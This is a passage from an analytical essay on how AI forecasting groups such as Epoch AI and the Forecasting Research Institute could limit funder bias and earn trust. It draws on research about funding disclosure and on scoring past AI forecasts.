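The fund would work less well for forecasts about the whole industry, because the companies' interests don't offset each other there. Nobody can check these forecasts by taking a second reading, as an inspector can with a smokestack. The closest substitute is to pay a second group to answer the same question before it sees the first group's answer. If one group said 2031 and the other 2036, readers wouldn't know which was right, but they would learn how much the date depends on the analyst's choices. Donors, ministries and insurers would be better funders for this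 work than AI companies.

### Epoch AI's client rules

Epoch AI has published sensible criteria for choosing clients. It looks for editorial independence over anything it can publish, favours projects with public results, charges at least as much as industry consultants, and promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

The pricing rule may protect quality as well as income. Epoch says it uses the rule to avoid subsidising its partners, but Gujarat's cheap audits show another danger of low fees, which is that a client who pays too little for careful work may not get it. The drawback is that a group loses more income when a client paying a higher fee leaves.

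The rules on independence and publication do little for work that stays private. Epoch could partly address this by listing the subject and date of each private report, with a delay for sensitive government work. It could also state in every commissioned publication whether the client saw a draft and whether the client asked for changes.

The disclosure rule covers clients' names but not their fees. Readers therefore can't calculate what share of Epoch's income comes from the organizations it studies, tell whether one AI company pays more than all the other clients together, or test for bias as researchers did with Indian credit ratings.

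Clients may object to publishing exact prices because these would help the next client bargain. Epoch could instead report each client's share of annual income in bands, such as under 2%, 2–5% and 5–10%, and give one total for all AI companies. Transluce already publishes percentages for some of its donors.

Epoch AI says it asks itself the same questions these rules address, but no outsider checks its answers. An accountant could confirm the percentages each year at little cost. A board member with no ties to the clients or the main foundation could read the private contracts and report any that limit what Epoch may say.

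### Caps and registers

A cap on income from any one client suits large groups better than small ones. If a group has an income of $5 million, a 10% cap allows $500,000 from one client, enough for two studies at $250,000 each. If its income is $1 million, the cap allows only $100,000, which is too little for one study. A small group could instead meet the cap on average over three years.

The cap should also cover AI companies as a group, because they share an interest in forecasts of growth. A reasonable version would allow at most 10% from any one AI company and 20% from all of them combined. The mixed group in the comparison would pass, with 4% and 12%, and the group funded mostly by fees would fail both limits. METR's refusal of all such money is simpler to explain and check, but it depends on generous donors.

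A strict cap on foundation funding could do more harm than good. Epoch raised about $1.7 million in 2025 from sources other than Coefficient Giving. If it had limited Coefficient to half of its income, it could have accepted only another $1.7 million, for a total of $3.4 million, which is about a third less than it spent. Long grants and a reserve would reduce the risk to independence without shrinking the research.

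Registering a method in advance works best when the result doesn't exist yet. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could publish a survey's questions, panel selection rules and plan for summarising the answers before anyone responds. Epoch could publish the computing budget and software it will use in an evaluation before running it. Doing so would have made OpenAI's and Epoch's different scores for o3 easier to compare.

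Registration is less useful for forecasts based on past trends, because the data are already public. An analyst choosing between fourfold and twofold annual growth can work out both dates in a minute and then register the more convenient method. A better rule would require forecasters to publish the result under every trend a competent critic might defend, and to explain their choice of headline forecast.

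A public register could also list each commissioned forecast when the client signs the contract. The client could still keep a forecast private, but readers would know if it had ordered five and published only one.

### What lowers bias and what raises trust

Careful methods don't necessarily persuade readers to trust sponsored research. *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested how American physicians responded to summaries of invented drug trials. Each of the 269 physicians saw three summaries, which differed in rigour and in whether they named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health or no funder (The Incidental Economist, *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*). The physicians recognised the more rigorous trials, but they were less willing to believe or act on a trial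 funded by a drug company, however rigorous it was.

According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), the researchers were concerned that physicians trusted even large, well-designed trials less when a company funded them, and thought that rigour should matter more than funding. The Incidental Economist replies that the physicians may have been rational, since a summary can't show whether a company withheld data or left other trials unpublished. Sponsored trials do well on most quality checks and still favour the sponsor, which supports the physicians' caution.

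Other doctors have reacted differently. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* found that disclosing industry funding made no difference to how Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of an invented drug. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners, though a smaller one remains possible.

In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) report a larger survey of economists and the American public. They asked people how far they believed a finding, then revealed a conflict of interest and asked how this changed their view. On average, trust fell by 28%. When a researcher who studied a trading strategy had received money from a company that used such strategies, trust fell by 40% if the money was a consulting fee and by 34% if it was a research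 grant. This comparison provides little evidence about foundations, because the grant also came from a company with a stake in the finding.

The amount of money mattered surprisingly little. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37%, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by 44%. Control over the paper mattered much more. Trust fell by 52% if a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12% if the company had waived that right.

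These percentages are rough. Barrios and colleagues converted verbal answers into numbers, counting "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" less as 50%. People also knew the survey was about conflicts of interest and rated each finding before and after learning of a conflict, which may have encouraged them to change their answers. The AEA RCT Registry (2026) lists a follow-up that avoids before-and-after ratings by comparing separate groups, with a target of 20,878 people.

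Adding a respected partner doesn't seem to offset the credibility lost by including an interested one. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) described a planned study of the health effects of trans fats. Including Kellogg's, a food company, lowered the study's perceived fairness by 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. Including the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, raised it by 0.41, and including Purdue University made no clear difference.

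Safeguards had only a modest effect in two experiments reported in a later paper, *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*. The second experiment tested a contract keeping the company at arm's length, an independent advisory board and open data. A partnership between Purdue and Kellogg's scored 4.45 for fairness with no safeguards and 5.01 with all three, while a partnership between Purdue and the advocacy group scored 5.81 with none. Having two or three safeguards was no better than having one.

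Open science may not do much for public trust either. *No harm in being self-corrective* describes earlier studies in which hearing about reforms such as open data and preregistration either had no effect on people's trust in psychology or reduced it. This may be because people were surprised to learn that psychologists didn't already work this way.

| Safeguard | Does it lower bias? | Does it raise trust? |
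|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled pay and repeat checks | Yes, as a bundle in Gujarat | Not tested there |
| Client gives up the right to review | Probably, since it has fewer chances to soften a finding | Yes, in the survey by Barrios and colleagues |
| Open data | Somewhat, because outsiders can find errors | A little at best |
| Smaller fees | Probably, since the group has less to lose | Only slightly |
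| Publishing fee amounts | Indirectly, by letting outsiders measure bias | Unclear |
| No money from the company assessed | Removes one motive for bias | Probably, judging by the Kellogg's experiments |

A group that cared only about its reputation might advertise that clients can't review its reports but skip the expensive repeat checks, which would make it look more independent than it was. Conversely, a well-run pooled fund might still make readers suspicious because the money came from AI companies. Epoch and FRI would do best to adopt the rules that reduce bias, even those that don't improve their image. Barring clients from reviewing reports is the easiest place to start, because it costs very little and probably both reduces bias and improves their image.

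Readers also have to see the disclosure. *Disclosure of study funding and author conflicts of interest in press releases* found that most news stories and press releases about industry-funded studies didn't mention the funding. Someone who sees an Epoch chart in a newspaper won't see a note on Epoch's funding page, so the client's name should appear on the chart.

In a 2023 survey reported in *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*, 70% of American adults thought scientists were more likely to withhold than publish a finding that went against their organisation's interests. A public register of commissioned work would address the same suspicion about forecasting groups if it showed that they had published unwelcome findings too.

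### Track records as an outside check

Scoring past forecasts lets readers judge a group by its accuracy as well as its funding. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a member of FRI's expert panel compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened since. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

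For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three hours, by METR's measure, by the end of the year, but it did so in April.

The company leaders had far more to gain from optimism than the superforecasters did, yet their errors were smaller. This can happen because a forecast's error has two parts:

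average squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a company leader's predictions are six months too early on average and vary randomly, with a standard deviation of six months. The typical error is √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 months. An unbiased outsider with much less information, whose errors have a standard deviation of 24 months, does far worse. Readers who know about the leader's bias can also correct for it by adding six months.

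Todd's review doesn't show that company leaders are better forecasters in general. AI advanced unusually fast in those 18 months, which made anyone with a motive to predict fast progress look more accurate. If AI had stalled, the same optimism might have produced the largest errors. The forecasts also aren't independent tests, since the same burst of progress made many of the cautious ones wrong.

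A stricter scoring method gives AI company leaders much worse marks. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous site that grades prominent predictions, had settled five of them by August and judged four wrong. Three of those four came from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The site counts a prediction that comes true a year late as wrong, while Todd treats it as nearly right. The site also picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably more extreme than most.

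Epoch and FRI could make their records easier to score by attaching short-term predictions to their long-term forecasts. For example, fourfold annual growth in computing implies a 16-fold increase after two years, while twofold annual growth implies a fourfold increase, so readers could see which rate was closer long before 2031 or 2036. Over time, readers could also check whether forecasts commissioned by AI companies erred towards optimism more often than the rest.

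Scoring forecasts can reveal bias but may not prevent it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that people's judgments leaned towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants seem to have believed their biased assessments. Even a forecaster who wants a good score may therefore need someone else to check their work if they sincerely agree with a client.

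Checking a group's forecasts against independent ones has become much cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on standard questions, whereas hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A donor or journalist could put a commissioned report's short-term questions to several AI systems and ask the group to explain any large differences. It's still unclear how well these systems handle less standard questions, such as what would happen if a policy changed. The most widely available models also come from the companies whose prospects are in question, so it would be wise to use models from several rival companies.
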